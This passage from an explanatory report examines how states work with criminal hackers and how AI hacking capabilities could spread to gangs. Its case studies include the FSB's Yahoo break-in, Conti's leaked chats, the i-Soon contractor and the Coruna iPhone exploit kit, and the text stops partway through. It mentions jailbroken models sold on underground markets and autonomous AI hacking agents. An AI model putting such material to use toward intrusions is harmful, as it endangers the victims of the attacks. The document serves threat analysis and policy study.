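# How State-Criminal Proxy Relationships Could Spread Dangerous AI Capabilities

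## What is a state-criminal proxy relationship, and how could it spread AI capabilities?

A state-criminal proxy relationship is an often unspoken arrangement in which criminal hackers do work that serves a government, and the government pays them, protects them or leaves them alone. For example, an intelligence service might have an AI system that finds software flaws and writes code to exploit them. If the service also works with a ransomware gang, a group that locks or steals victims' data and demands money, the gang could end up with the AI system.

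As of December 2026, no state is publicly known to have given a criminal group an AI capability of that order. The question still matters because such systems now exist. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that the best AI agents can carry out complex hacking tasks on their own, including finding previously unknown vulnerabilities. Whether a gang would get hold of one depends on its arrangement with the service and on what exactly "the AI system" consists of.

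### Who counts as a proxy

Researchers have no agreed definition of a cyber proxy. *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash, 2026), a study of Russia's war on Ukraine for the London policy institute Chatham House, defines the term broadly, as any non-state actor that takes part in malicious cyber operations with some degree of "state direction, sponsorship or alignment". It places these actors on a spectrum.

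Hackers commissioned by intelligence services are at one end of the spectrum. They carry out tasks for the state but may choose their own timing, methods or tools. The middle includes ransomware gangs that the state tolerates as long as they leave domestic targets alone, contractors who break into systems for a fee, and patriotic "hacktivists" who mostly direct themselves. Commercial enablers are at the far end. These are hosting companies, anonymity services and cryptocurrency businesses that knowingly serve malicious customers, for profit or out of conviction. Hakmeh and colleagues warn against treating the spectrum as a tidy line, since groups rebrand, split, and occupy more than one position at once.

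For tracing where capabilities go, it is more useful to define a cyber proxy narrowly, as a non-state actor whose hacking serves a state that directs, supports or knowingly tolerates it. A definition based on "alignment" with a state is looser, and could include a hacker who happens to dislike the same countries as the government but whom the government has never noticed. The narrower definition also excludes a hosting company with no tie to any government, though that company may well sell to proxies.

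### Two ways of sorting the relationships

The political scientist Tim Maurer sorts proxy relationships by how much control the state has, from delegation through orchestration to sanctioning. He describes this range in *Cyberspace and International Relations* (2019), a dissertation that includes the earlier book *Cyber Mercenaries*.

Under delegation, the state hands tasks to a group that it effectively controls. Mannan (2020), reviewing Maurer's book in *Projecting Power*, gives the standard example of an American defence contractor, whose staff the government screens and watches closely. Under orchestration, the state gives money, logistical support or intelligence to a group that already shares its goals, but controls it less tightly. Under sanctioning, the state knows what the hackers are doing and could act against them, but chooses not to. ("Sanctioning" here means approval, not economic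 sanctions.) A country can move from one type of relationship to another. Weber (2018), in *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations*, reports Maurer's view that China went from sanctioning in the 1990s to orchestration and then, under Xi Jinping, to delegation.

*Dark Covenant* (2021), by Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence on hacking groups, offers a second scheme, which distinguishes three kinds of tie between the Russian state and criminals. A direct tie is a precise link between a state institution and a criminal, such as a security service officer recruited from the criminal underground. In an indirect tie, no such link can be established, but there are clear signs that the government is using a criminal's people or equipment. A tacit tie involves neither a precise link nor clear signs of use, but a gang's targets and timing happen to suit the state, and the state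 ignores the gang's crimes.

The two schemes overlap less than they seem to. Four situations involving an invented ransomware gang, Tin Lantern, illustrate this.

| What is happening | Maurer | Recorded Future |
|---|---|---|
| Tin Lantern extorts foreign companies that its government would like to see weakened. The police know and do nothing. | Sanctioning | Tacit |
| Files that Tin Lantern stole keep turning up in the hands of the intelligence service. Nobody can show how they get there. | Sanctioning, or orchestration if the service gives support in return | Indirect |
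| An officer gives money and servers to the gang, whose members share the government's politics. Leaked chats name the officer. | Orchestration | Direct |
| The service picks the gang's targets, checks its work and can call it off. No outsider has seen any sign of this. | Delegation | Tacit, as far as anyone outside can tell |

Maurer's categories are based on what the state does, while Recorded Future's are based largely on what an investigator can show. Outsiders have the least evidence of state control in the last row, where that control is greatest.

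A state that merely tolerates a gang gives it only freedom from arrest, so if Tin Lantern in the first row has an excellent AI hacking system, the system probably came from somewhere else. Under delegation or orchestration, the state already supplies something, so the system could have come from the state. An analyst who sees only a tacit tie cannot tell which of these situations it is.

These relationships also change over time. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0*, which covers 2024 and 2025, finds that Russian authorities have moved from passively tolerating cybercriminals to actively managing them, with selective enforcement and staged arrests. It also describes leaked messages in which criminal leaders appear to take tasks from intelligence intermediaries. Active management brings more contact between the state and criminals, which a transfer of AI capabilities would require.

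### Plausible deniability

Plausible deniability is a state's ability to deny an operation because nobody can publicly show its link to the people who carried it out. A victim's own intelligence agency may be quite sure who gave the order but unable to explain how it knows without exposing a source. And, as Mannan points out, tracing an attack to a server in some country does not by itself connect it to that country's government.

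States use proxies for reasons besides deniability, and a state's reason gives a clue about which side has the better tools. Mannan also lists a talent gap. In many countries, private hackers had the skills before the government did, and the government's new cyber units struggled to recruit. If a state uses a gang for this reason, the gang is the expert and the state's service has few techniques to offer it.

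Canfil (2016), in *Honing Cyber Attribution*, considers the opposite case, in which governments have better capabilities than the criminals they use. The usual economic reason for delegating, that the agent is the specialist, then no longer applies, so states must gain something else, and deniability is the obvious candidate. The worry about AI concerns this case, because a state could give a gang capabilities it lacks. But deniability also gives the state a reason to withhold some tools, since a gang provides poor cover if it uses a tool that only one government could have built.

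People who design a relationship to be deniable will probably leave little trace of any AI capabilities they transfer. The absence of a documented case is therefore less reassuring than it would be in, say, the legal arms trade, but it is not evidence that transfers are happening in secret.

### What "the AI system" might be

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. Most users of a frontier model have only *hosted access*, meaning the model runs on someone else's servers and they use it through an account or key that the operator can revoke. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, and no one can recall the copies once they are downloaded.

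A model usually needs an *agent framework* to do much hacking. This is the software around the model that lets it plan, use tools and carry out many steps with little human input. *Distillation* is training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. A group with only hosted access to a model could in principle use distillation to build its own, which it could keep using after its account closed.

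Finally, a service could keep the AI to itself and pass on only what the AI produced, most likely an *exploit*, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. An exploit is called a *zero-day* exploit while the software's maker has no fix. An exploit would let Tin Lantern break into systems with one particular flaw until the maker repairs it, whereas the model and the framework would let it keep looking for new flaws.

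### Four routes

*Diffusion* is the spread of a capability from the few actors who first have it to others. A capability could spread from an intelligence service to a gang like Tin Lantern in four ways: the service could transfer it deliberately, it could leak through people who work with both, brokers could resell it, or the gang could adopt it independently.

In a deliberate transfer, the service gives criminals the tool for a job or as payment. The clearest official statement of this possibility is in *EU SOCTA 2025* (2025), an assessment of organised crime by Europol, the EU police agency. It suggests that criminals who cooperate with "hybrid threat actors", chiefly states that use sabotage, cyberattacks and disinformation to destabilise others, might gain "cutting-edge tools that criminal networks can use later". Later in the same discussion, Europol drops the "might" and lists "advanced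 tools" among the things criminals gain. It gives no example in either place. It is reasonable to read this as the informed expectation of an agency that sees a good deal of police intelligence, but it does not document a transfer and is not specifically about AI.

Capabilities can leak without any decision by the service when the same people work for both sides and carry code, access or know-how from one job to the other. Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, told Euronews (2025) that cybercriminals work for a state actor by day and at night "carry out their actions" for their own profit. Recorded Future describes one way this arrangement begins, in which Russian authorities spot a gifted malware author, arrest them, and offer a choice between prison and paid work for the state. Neither account says that these people took the state's tools home, but both show that the opportunity exists.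 That opportunity matters a lot when the capability is software that fits on a disk or a password that someone can memorize. Maurer saw the danger before AI was part of it, and Weber quotes the "potential proliferation of capabilities" as one of the reasons states should want tighter control over their proxies.

Brokers can supply Tin Lantern without its government's help. According to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), underground markets now sell custom AI models, AI hacking services and "jailbroken" models, which have been manipulated into ignoring their safety rules. States also buy from criminals. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) calls hybrid threat actors "simply another customer" of crime-as-a-service, the trade in which criminals rent out their tools and skills. A state and a gang may therefore own the same product because they bought it from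 the same seller.

In independent adoption, a gang starts using AI on its own, by downloading an open-weight model or opening an account with a hosted one. This route is becoming more useful to gangs. Axios reports that open-weight models are approaching the hacking ability of the leading American companies' models. CyberScoop, summarising an Anthropic report on misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, writes that AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals. The Google analyst John Hultquist predicted to CyberScoop that AI would on average help small criminal outfits more than state hackers, partly because spies cannot risk the attention that fast automated attacks attract.

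Only deliberate transfer and leakage through shared people are proxy channels in the strict sense, because criminals get the capability through their tie to the state. Resale and independent adoption would continue even if every government cut its ties with gangs. A broker's sale to a gang on a government's instructions is harder to classify, but it is a deliberate transfer through a middleman. If outsiders steal a tool from a government and publish it, a gang that downloads it has adopted it independently, because it needed no relationship with the state to get it.

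Sorting the evidence about AI and hacking in this way shows that much of it is less relevant to proxies than it seems. Suppose a Russian intelligence unit and a Russian ransomware gang use the same model in the same month. Any of the four routes could explain this, but independent adoption is the simplest explanation because it doesn't require anything secret to have happened. To attribute the case to a proxy channel, an investigator would want to show that the state had the capability first, that the gang could not easily have bought or downloaded it, and that an identifiable person or exchange connects the two.

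### When criminals supply the state

Capability also moves from criminals to the state, and there are public examples of this. The Iranian state took up hacking groups that had started independently, and some of their members went on to train people in the intelligence services, according to Mannan's account of Maurer's research. Recorded Future cites a Russian hacker who said that the cyber centre of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, had few technical staff of its own and regularly brought in outsiders. The Record's *How the war in Ukraine has strengthened the Kremlin's ties with cybercriminals* describes how hackers who leak Ukrainians' personal data can also sell the databases to Russian state-sponsored groups.

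AI could spread the same way. A gang that has spent a year building an agent framework around an open-weight model may be well ahead of a slow-moving government office, and its protectors may ask for a copy. If Tin Lantern and the intelligence service that protects it are found running identical software, the service may have got it from Tin Lantern.

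## How have states worked with criminal hackers?

In the best-documented cases, stolen data and tools mostly go from hackers to the state, and officials give money, protection and information in return. In one Chinese case, an intelligence officer allegedly gave a hacker an advanced exploit.

The evidence varies in quality. A US indictment contains accusations that a grand jury thought strong enough for a trial, but most of the hackers charged in these cases live in Russia or China and will probably never be tried. Leaked chats are more candid, because the people writing them did not expect outsiders to read them, but they also contain many rumours about their boss.

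### The Yahoo break-in

The hacker Alexsey Belan was facing charges in the United States when police in a European country arrested him in June 2013. He escaped to Russia before they could extradite him, and Russia received an Interpol notice to detain him. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo* (2017), two FSB officers, Dmitry Dokuchaev and his superior Igor Sushchin, put him to work instead of detaining him. The FBI's point of contact in Moscow for cybercrime was an FSB unit whose officers took part in the scheme.

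The officers wanted to read other people's email. In late 2014, Belan copied at least part of Yahoo's user database, which held information on more than 500 million accounts, and got into Yahoo's internal tool for managing accounts. These let him and the officers forge cookies, the small files a website uses to recognise someone who has already logged in. Prosecutors allege that the group opened at least 6,500 accounts this way. The targets included Russian journalists, Russian and American officials, and employees of a Russian cybersecurity company.

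Belan kept his freedom and used the same access to make money. He searched Yahoo users' email for credit card and gift card numbers, stole the contacts of at least 30 million accounts for a spam campaign, and earned commissions by redirecting some of Yahoo's search traffic. The officers also allegedly gave him sensitive information about the FSB's investigations of hackers and its techniques for identifying them, which would have helped him avoid the police in other countries. This information was a kind of secret capability, and the officers could share it with little risk because a victim who finds a break-in can't tell that the intruder had advice on how not to get caught.

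The software went from Belan to the officers. Prosecutors list the code Yahoo used to create its cookies among the trade secrets that Belan stole and that he and the officers then possessed.

When a target had an account with Google or another provider, the FSB officers paid Karim Baratov, a hacker for hire in Canada, for each password. Baratov pleaded guilty in November 2017 and was later sentenced to five years in prison. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *International Hacker-For-Hire Who Conspired With and Aided Russian FSB Officers Sentenced*, he admitted that he had agreed and tried to hack at least 80 accounts for one of the FSB conspirators, and that he had hacked more than 11,000 in total since about 2010, so his work for the FSB was less than 1% of his hacking.

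Baratov's guilty plea is the strongest evidence in the Yahoo case, and stronger than most of the evidence in other cases, but it covers only his own role. No court has tested the allegations about Belan, including that the FSB protected him and shared secrets with him.

### Evil Corp's family ties

Maksim Yakubets ran Evil Corp, a Moscow gang that took about $300 million from its victims, with help from his father, brother and two cousins. His father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, had been a senior official of Vympel, a secretive FSB unit. The UK National Crime Agency's *Evil Corp* (2024) describes how Benderskiy used his status and contacts to help the gang build relationships with Russian intelligence officials. Yakubets handled most of the liaison himself, and developed or tried to develop contacts in the FSB, the foreign intelligence service (SVR) and military intelligence (GRU).

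According to the agency, before 2019 the intelligence services tasked Evil Corp with cyberattacks and espionage against NATO allies. In return, the gang got protection. After the United States imposed sanctions and announced indictments in December 2019, Benderskiy arranged security for senior members and made sure the Russian authorities did not pursue them.

The agency does not identify any operation that Evil Corp carried out for the services, or any payment for one. It draws on police intelligence, an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reports from private companies and public material. The agency has pursued the gang for years, so it is probably right that the services gave the gang tasks, but outsiders can't check this or tell whether the tasks were a few favours or steady work.

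Evil Corp had its own malware, Dridex, which it rented out to other criminals. The measures of December 2019 forced it to drop Dridex. It then wrote several new ransomware programs and switched to a different tool for getting into networks, and from 2022 some of its remaining members used LockBit, a ransomware program rented out by another gang. Although Evil Corp had unusually good state connections and needed new tools quickly, it appears to have got them from its own programmers and the criminal market. This is weak evidence that the intelligence services were unwilling to share their tools. They may have had nothing suitable, since spies want to stay unnoticed and a ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid.

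### Requests in the Conti and Trickbot chats

Conti was a ransomware gang that shared leaders, staff and infrastructure with Trickbot, an older group that began with malware that stole banking logins. Both answered to a boss known as Stern. When the war in Ukraine began in early 2022, Conti publicly backed the Russian government, and a Ukrainian researcher responded by publishing its internal messages. Trickbot's messages came out that May. *Conti Leaks*, an analysis by Trellix, a security company with Russian-speaking researchers, covers about 200,000 messages that the two groups wrote between 2020 and 2022.

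In three places in the leaked documents, the Conti gang seems to be working on someone else's request. The first dates from July 2020, days after the British, American and Canadian governments accused Cozy Bear, a Russian state hacking group, of trying to steal vaccine research. WIRED's *Leaked ransomware documents show Conti helping Putin from the shadows* (2022) reports that Stern and a senior member called Professor discussed setting up an office for "government topics". Stern mentioned an outsider who paid the group, but didn't say what for, and the two talked about taking over targets from this source. Professor wrote that "they want a lot about Covid at the moment" and that Cozy Bear was already working through the list.

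Around the same time, the gang broke into Academi, the American private military company formerly called Blackwater. Stern told his staff to look for chats, contracts, personal information, emails and accounts. Trellix traces the request to one of two "offices" that sometimes gave Conti special jobs. It thinks one of the two was probably the FSB's St Petersburg headquarters, whose address appears in Conti's chats.

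The last request concerned Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group that had helped the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny identify the men who poisoned him. Rapid7 (2022), another security company, dates the conversation to 9 April 2021 and takes it as a sign that the FSB wanted Bellingcat's files on Navalny and was paying for part of the gang's work. According to Trellix's John Fokker in The Record's *Inside Conti leaks*, one member told the other to save the material in a folder labelled "Navalny FSB".

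The Bellingcat request has the best support, because some of the evidence comes from outside the chats. The Intercept (2022) reports that Bellingcat's executive director, Christo Grozev, said his organisation had received a warning that a cybercrime group had hacked one of its contributors on the FSB's orders. Even so, Fokker told The Record that nobody knows whether a state guided the hackers. He suggested that the files might have been their "get out of jail free card". On that reading, the gang didn't need an order to collect material that the FSB would value and keep it in case of trouble.

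Some Trickbot members thought they had protection. *Trickbot in Light of Trickleaks Data* (2023), by the American intelligence company Nisos, describes how a senior member called Silver calmed a nervous colleague after arrests abroad. Silver wrote that the interior ministry would expect a payoff, but that the FSB and the SVR were on their side or neutral. Two other members agreed that Stern was the gang's link to the head of an FSB department, and one wondered whether the FSB was controlling Stern.

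The U.S. Department of the Treasury is more confident of a link. Its *United States and United Kingdom Sanction Members of Russia-Based Trickbot Cybercrime Gang* (2023) described current members of Trickbot as "associated with Russian Intelligence Services", but didn't publish its evidence. Nisos searched the Trickbot chats from June 2020 to November 2021 for government ties and found no direct link. Both could be right, since the Treasury presumably had intelligence that Nisos lacked. But they also gave different names for Bentley, one of the gang's senior managers, which is a reason to be careful about what his colleagues believed he knew.

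Conti's most mundane messages may be the most useful for understanding how capabilities spread, because they show how the gang got its tools. Its staff paid a French company to get them a commercial security product. They bought one malicious program from its makers and copied the design of another from a criminal forum. When Stern, the gang's boss, wanted to exploit a particular brand of network device, he messaged all his contacts to ask who could work out the flaw and build a scanner for it. A programmer suggested a flaw that was already public. Stern would hardly have needed to ask around like this if someone in the intelligence services had been supplying him generously. He might have kept such a supplier secret from his staff, but then he would also have had to keep the tools from the people who did the hacking.

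### China's contractors and freelancers

Chinese security agencies have bought much of their hacking from registered companies. The best known is i-Soon, whose internal documents appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2024. In March 2025, US prosecutors unsealed charges against eight i-Soon employees and two officers of China's police ministry, the Ministry of Public Security, according to Nextgov's *US charges 12 Chinese nationals for hacks into government systems* (2025).

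The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* describes i-Soon, a business with more than 100 employees at times and revenue in the tens of millions of dollars in 2021. Its main customers were China's police ministry and its civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security. i-Soon worked with at least 43 of their bureaus across the country and charged roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, plus a fee for analysing the contents. Sometimes a bureau requested a particular target. At other times i-Soon hacked first and then offered the data to several bureaus, which sometimes operated independently of one another.

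i-Soon sold tools too. One product sent deceptive emails and built copies of websites to trick people into giving up their details, another cracked passwords, and others took over accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Twitter. The company also advertised an "arsenal" of zero-days and trained police employees to hack without its help. In 2018, prosecutors allege, the police ministry used i-Soon's Gmail tool to get into the account of an employee at a New York newspaper. In this relationship the contractor was the expert, and the state bought expertise from it.

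i-Soon also got a little access from the police. In May 2017 an officer gave it the administrator's username and password for the website of another New York publication, one that opposes the Chinese Communist Party. i-Soon later sold the police a spreadsheet of internet addresses in China from which people had visited the site, so that the police could look for dissidents.

The indictment also shows how employees can take capabilities with them when they leave. Liang Guodong worked at i-Soon when it sent deceptive emails with fake login pages to the Defense Intelligence Agency. Seven months later, in May 2018, he had left the company and used the same method on about 63 accounts at the US Department of Commerce and one of its agencies. Both attempts failed. i-Soon evidently had no way to take back what Liang knew, though he may still have been working for the state.

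No court has tested these charges yet, but the leaked files make them some of the best-supported that prosecutors have made public since the start of 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* also covers alleged members of APT27, who prosecutors say hacked for the two ministries as freelancers. ("APT" stands for "advanced persistent threat", researchers' label for skilled and patient hacking groups.) Nextgov links the freelancers to Silk Typhoon, a hacking unit that had recently broken into the US Treasury.

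i-Soon's business was mostly government work. The hackers whom researchers call APT41 had a large criminal business as well. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Seven International Cyber Defendants, Including “Apt41” Actors, Charged*, five Chinese men broke into more than 100 companies and other organisations. Three of them worked through a company called Chengdu 404. The victims included foreign governments and pro-democracy politicians in Hong Kong, who would interest an intelligence service. But the hackers also used victims' computers to generate cryptocurrency and attacked a charity that fights global poverty with ransomware. Two of them stole or created virtual money inside video games to sell, and sometimes used their access to games companies to shut out rival thieves.

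In this case, prosecutors offered much more evidence of hacking than of state direction. One defendant allegedly boasted of connections to the Ministry of State Security, and the acting US attorney said that some of the men thought their ties to China gave them "free license" to steal. Jeffrey Rosen, then deputy attorney general, argued that China deliberately lets such hackers attack foreigners because they will also help the state. Rosen was describing toleration, which Maurer calls sanctioning. In their announcement, prosecutors named no official who had asked for anything and mentioned no tool that came from the state. The men used some sophisticated methods, such as tampering with a software company's product to reach its customers, as well as exploits and tools that anyone could download.

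A less famous Chinese case comes closest to the kind of transfer people worry about with AI. In July 2020 a grand jury charged two hackers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged*, they worked with the ministry's Guangdong branch while also attacking victims around the world for their own profit. When one of them had trouble getting into the mail server of a Burmese human rights group, according to the indictment, a ministry officer gave him malware containing a zero-day exploit for a popular web browser.

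If this is true, a state gave a valuable tool to someone it knew to be a hacker, who also ran a criminal business. The officer passed on a finished exploit but not whatever means the ministry had of finding more. Until the browser's maker fixed the flaw, though, the hacker could also have used the exploit on his own victims, and the officer would have had trouble stopping him or even finding out.

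### State hackers who work with ransomware gangs

Iranian and North Korean state hackers have helped ransomware gangs. Many gangs let outside criminals, called affiliates, use their ransomware in exchange for a share of the ransom. To get into a victim's network, an affiliate can buy access from an access broker, a hacker who specialises in break-ins.

An Iranian group known as Pioneer Kitten started as a broker of this kind, offering access on criminal marketplaces. It later worked directly with affiliates of three ransomware operations, NoEscape, Ransomhouse and ALPHV, for a percentage of the ransoms. The hackers helped to lock victims' networks and plan the extortion, and were deliberately vague with their partners about where they came from. *Iran-based Cyber Actors Enabling Ransomware Attacks on US Organizations* (2024), a joint warning by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and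 a Defense Department cybercrime centre, traces the group's attacks on American organisations back to 2017. The victims included schools, local governments, banks and hospitals.

The same people also stole sensitive data from organisations in Israel and Azerbaijan, and the FBI considers those thefts work for the Iranian government. The FBI thinks the government probably did not approve the ransomware business, because the hackers worried about officials monitoring their cryptocurrency. If so, this is leakage through shared people, in which hackers working for the state sold some of their capabilities to foreign criminals without its permission. The criminals did not know the hackers worked for a state, and the Iranian government may have been unaware of these dealings.

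The FBI's reasoning is plausible but not conclusive, because the hackers might have had permission to earn money and still have wanted to hide how much. The evidence that they worked with gangs is strong, since it comes from the FBI's own investigation and reports from many victims.

The evidence from North Korea concerns a single victim. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, responded to a September 2024 attack that used Play, a ransomware program run by a closed group of criminals. The team found that Jumpy Pisces, a hacking group that belongs to North Korean military intelligence, had entered the network in May through a stolen user account. The North Koreans spread their tools to other machines and communicated with the tools on and off until early September. Then someone Unit 42 could not identify entered through the same account, removed the security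 software and ran the ransomware.

Unit 42 has "moderate confidence" that the two groups collaborated, and calls it the first recorded collaboration between Jumpy Pisces and an underground ransomware network. A third party could instead have stolen the account and sold it to both groups, but the timing makes this less likely. The North Koreans' tools stayed in contact with their control server until the day before the ransomware attack, and the server seems to have gone offline on the day of the attack, which would fit a handover from one group to the other.

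It is not known what the North Koreans received. They may have sold the access or taken a share of the ransom as an affiliate. Play's operators deny having affiliates, which would point to a sale, but a gang's account of its own business is weak evidence. Blackpoint Cyber (2026), a security company that later reviewed the case, gives only an "even chance" that the North Koreans acted as access brokers.

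Unit 42 also found Jumpy Pisces' spying program, DTrack, on the network, although security software had stopped it from running. Unit 42 does not report that the ransomware crew used DTrack. The North Koreans probably passed on their access to the network but not their malware.

### What changed hands

The table covers these cases, starting with those in which officials dealt with outside hackers and ending with the two in which state hackers dealt with gangs. Most entries are allegations or assessments.

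| Case | From the state or its hackers | From the criminals or contractors | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, Russia | Freedom from arrest; FSB information on how it identifies hackers; payment per password | Yahoo's user data and code; access to email accounts | Indictment; guilty plea by Baratov only |
| Evil Corp, Russia | Protection | Cyberattacks and espionage against NATO allies | Assessment by the National Crime Agency, with no operation named |
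| Conti and Trickbot, Russia | Apparently targets, payment and hope of protection | Apparently files on COVID-19, a military contractor and Navalny | Leaked chats; analysts disagree about state direction |
| i-Soon, China | $10,000 to $75,000 per inbox; requests; one stolen login | Stolen data, hacking tools and training | Indictment and leaked company files |
| APT27 freelancers, China | Direction from two ministries | Break-ins | Criminal charges |
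| APT41, China | Toleration | Possibly intelligence; no official request made public | Indictments, strong on hacking and weak on state direction |
| Guangdong hackers, China | A zero-day exploit | Break-ins for the ministry | Indictment |
| Pioneer Kitten, Iran | Access to victims' networks; help with extortion | A share of ransoms | FBI investigation; Tehran probably did not approve |
| Jumpy Pisces, North Korea | Access to one network | Unknown, presumably money | Unit 42, moderate confidence |

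States and hackers have repeatedly exchanged labour, access, data and protection. In the i-Soon case, a contractor supplied advanced tools to the state. The Guangdong case is the only one here in which the state supplied such tools to a hacker.

The public record does show this pattern, but there are several reasons not to read too much into it. One is that working relationships between states and criminal hackers are unusual. The NCSC's *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* quotes a 2023 British assessment that the Russian state's links to ransomware gangs very probably go no further than tolerance in most cases. A gang that the state merely tolerates gets no tools, but it also gets no tasks or payments, so its lack of state tools is little evidence of whether states guard their tools from the criminals they do work with.

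Another reason is that officials mostly chose hackers who did not need help. Belan could get into Yahoo, Evil Corp had its own programmers, and i-Soon sold hacking tools. In the Guangdong case, however, the hacker got stuck, and the officer then allegedly gave him a zero-day exploit. A single allegation can't establish a rule, but it fits the idea that states share tools when a proxy needs them for a job the state wants done. A gang without a good AI hacking system could easily be in that position.

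Tool transfers are also harder to see than the other exchanges. Conti's bosses had to tell staff to find files for an outsider, and those instructions ended up in the leak. Payments leave traces in bank records and on public cryptocurrency ledgers. An exploit can pass between two people in one message, and the victim's network may show only that an unknown intruder had a good exploit. If a criminal uses a state's malware, investigators may blame the state for his crime. Unit 42 recognised Jumpy Pisces partly by its tools, and a gang with the same tools could look much the same.

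How many tool transfers the one alleged case in the table suggests depends on how often outsiders learn of them. At a hypothetical rate of one in ten, it would suggest about ten transfers, and at one in two, about two. No one knows the real rate, and it probably differs between countries. It should be higher for Conti than for most gangs because Conti's private messages became public. Some of those messages are about buying and copying tools, which is evidence against the state regularly supplying them.

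These relationships also take years to become public. The National Crime Agency's account of Evil Corp's work for Russian intelligence appeared at least five years after that work began. Prosecutors charged the Yahoo hackers more than two years after Belan copied the user database. The i-Soon charges became public in 2025 and cover hacking from about 2016 to 2023, before AI agents could do much of a skilled hacker's job. If an intelligence officer gave a gang an AI hacking system in 2026, and the case took as long to surface as Yahoo's did, the public would learn of it in 2028 or later.

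## How have government hacking tools reached criminals before?

Hacking tools made for governments have reached other users through theft, resale and publication. The closest parallel to the worry that states could spread dangerous AI capabilities to criminals is an iPhone hacking kit called Coruna, which an American defence contractor probably built. A suspected Russian espionage group used it in the summer of 2025, and criminals in China were using it by December. There is no public evidence that any government gave it to the criminals.

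### Coruna's three known users

An iPhone has several layers of defence, so an attacker usually needs a series of exploits, called an exploit chain, to take full control of one. The Coruna kit contained five complete chains, made from 23 exploits, and selected one based on the phone's model and software. The victim only had to open a web page. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), Google's researchers found the kit three times in 2025, each time with a different user.

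In February they captured parts of a chain that a customer of a surveillance company was using. Such companies sell phone spyware, mostly to governments, but Google names neither the company nor the customer. In the summer (July, according to The Hacker News (2026)), the same code turned up on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including shops and local services. It attacked only selected iPhone users in one area. Google attributes this campaign to UNC6353, a suspected Russian espionage group. (Google gives "UNC" numbers to hackers it has not matched to a known group.)

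By December the kit was on a very large set of fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance, and it attacked vulnerable iPhones wherever they were. The group behind these sites, UNC6691, operates from China and is after money. Once the exploits had compromised a phone, a separate program searched it for cryptocurrency wallets and notes containing phrases such as "bank account". That program's log messages were in Chinese, and Google thinks a language model may have written some of them. UNC6691 therefore seems to have combined espionage-grade exploits with a much more ordinary program for stealing money.

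The security company iVerify estimates that the criminals infected about 42,000 phones. According to Briefly's *A Possible US Government iPhone-Hacking Toolkit*, which quotes WIRED, an iVerify partner with access to network traffic counted visits to one of the criminals' control servers. In CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known 'mass' iOS attack* (2026), iVerify's Spencer Parker says "at least" 42,000. The estimate could be too low if the criminals had other servers, or too high if the count included repeat visits. It doesn't cover the victims in Ukraine.

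The sightings are about five months apart, so Google first saw the criminals about ten months after the first known user. But each user may have had the kit for some time before Google noticed it. The newest iPhone software that Coruna could attack came out in December 2023, and Apple fixed the browser flaw used against it in January 2024. By the time Google saw the criminals using the exploits, they were about two years old and were being used against people who had not updated their phones.

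The owner of an exploit has good reason to keep it scarce until the software is fixed, because every extra user makes it more likely that somebody will notice the exploit and tell the software's maker. After the fix, the owner loses much less by selling it or giving it to a gang. Google suspects there is an active market in "second hand" zero-day exploits, but says it is unclear how Coruna changed hands.

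The criminals are more likely to have got the kit from someone who had a fuller copy than to have copied it from the hacked Ukrainian websites. Copying it from the websites might have been possible, since a kit that attacks phones over the web has to send them its code. *Coruna* (2026), by the Russian security company Kaspersky, describes how the company's researchers collected all of the kit's components from links that were still working. But the criminals once used a debug version of Coruna, in which the developers' own names for the exploits were still readable, and the Ukrainian websites are unlikely to have sent anyone that version.

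### Who built Coruna

Google doesn't say who built the kit, but notes that native English speakers seem to have written the comments in the exploits. In *Coruna Exploit* (2026), iVerify judges that the kit was very likely built by the United States, then leaked or stolen and resold. iVerify sells protection against such attacks, and some of its evidence is subjective. Its co-founder Rocky Cole told CyberScoop that remarks in the code reminded him of insider jokes among American defence programmers.

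Kaspersky has more solid evidence. In 2023 it discovered spyware on iPhones connected to its own office Wi-Fi and named the campaign Operation Triangulation. The Russian government blamed the US National Security Agency (NSA), which declined to comment. Coruna exploits two of the flaws used in that campaign. Kaspersky at first gave this overlap little weight. Its researcher Boris Larin told The Hacker News that public exploits for both flaws existed and that there was no evidence of shared code.

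Kaspersky then decrypted the kit and changed its mind. Five of Coruna's exploits attack the kernel, the core of the phone's operating system. One is an updated version of a Triangulation exploit, and the other four use the same underlying framework. Kaspersky is now confident that the same author wrote the kernel exploits in Coruna and Triangulation, but it doesn't say who (Kaspersky, 2026).

Two former employees of the American defence contractor L3Harris told TechCrunch that the company's hacking division, Trenchant, had developed at least part of Coruna, according to The Hacker News. Trenchant sells its tools only to the US government and its allies. The former employees were anonymous and could be wrong, but they said they knew the company's iPhone tools, and their account fits Kaspersky's analysis. An American origin is therefore likely, though not "definitely" established, as Schneier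 (2026) puts it in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*.

### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, was general manager of the Trenchant division by the time of his arrest, according to Lawfare. Between 2022 and 2025, he used his access to the company's secure network to steal at least eight exploit components that the company was supposed to sell only to the US government and selected allies.

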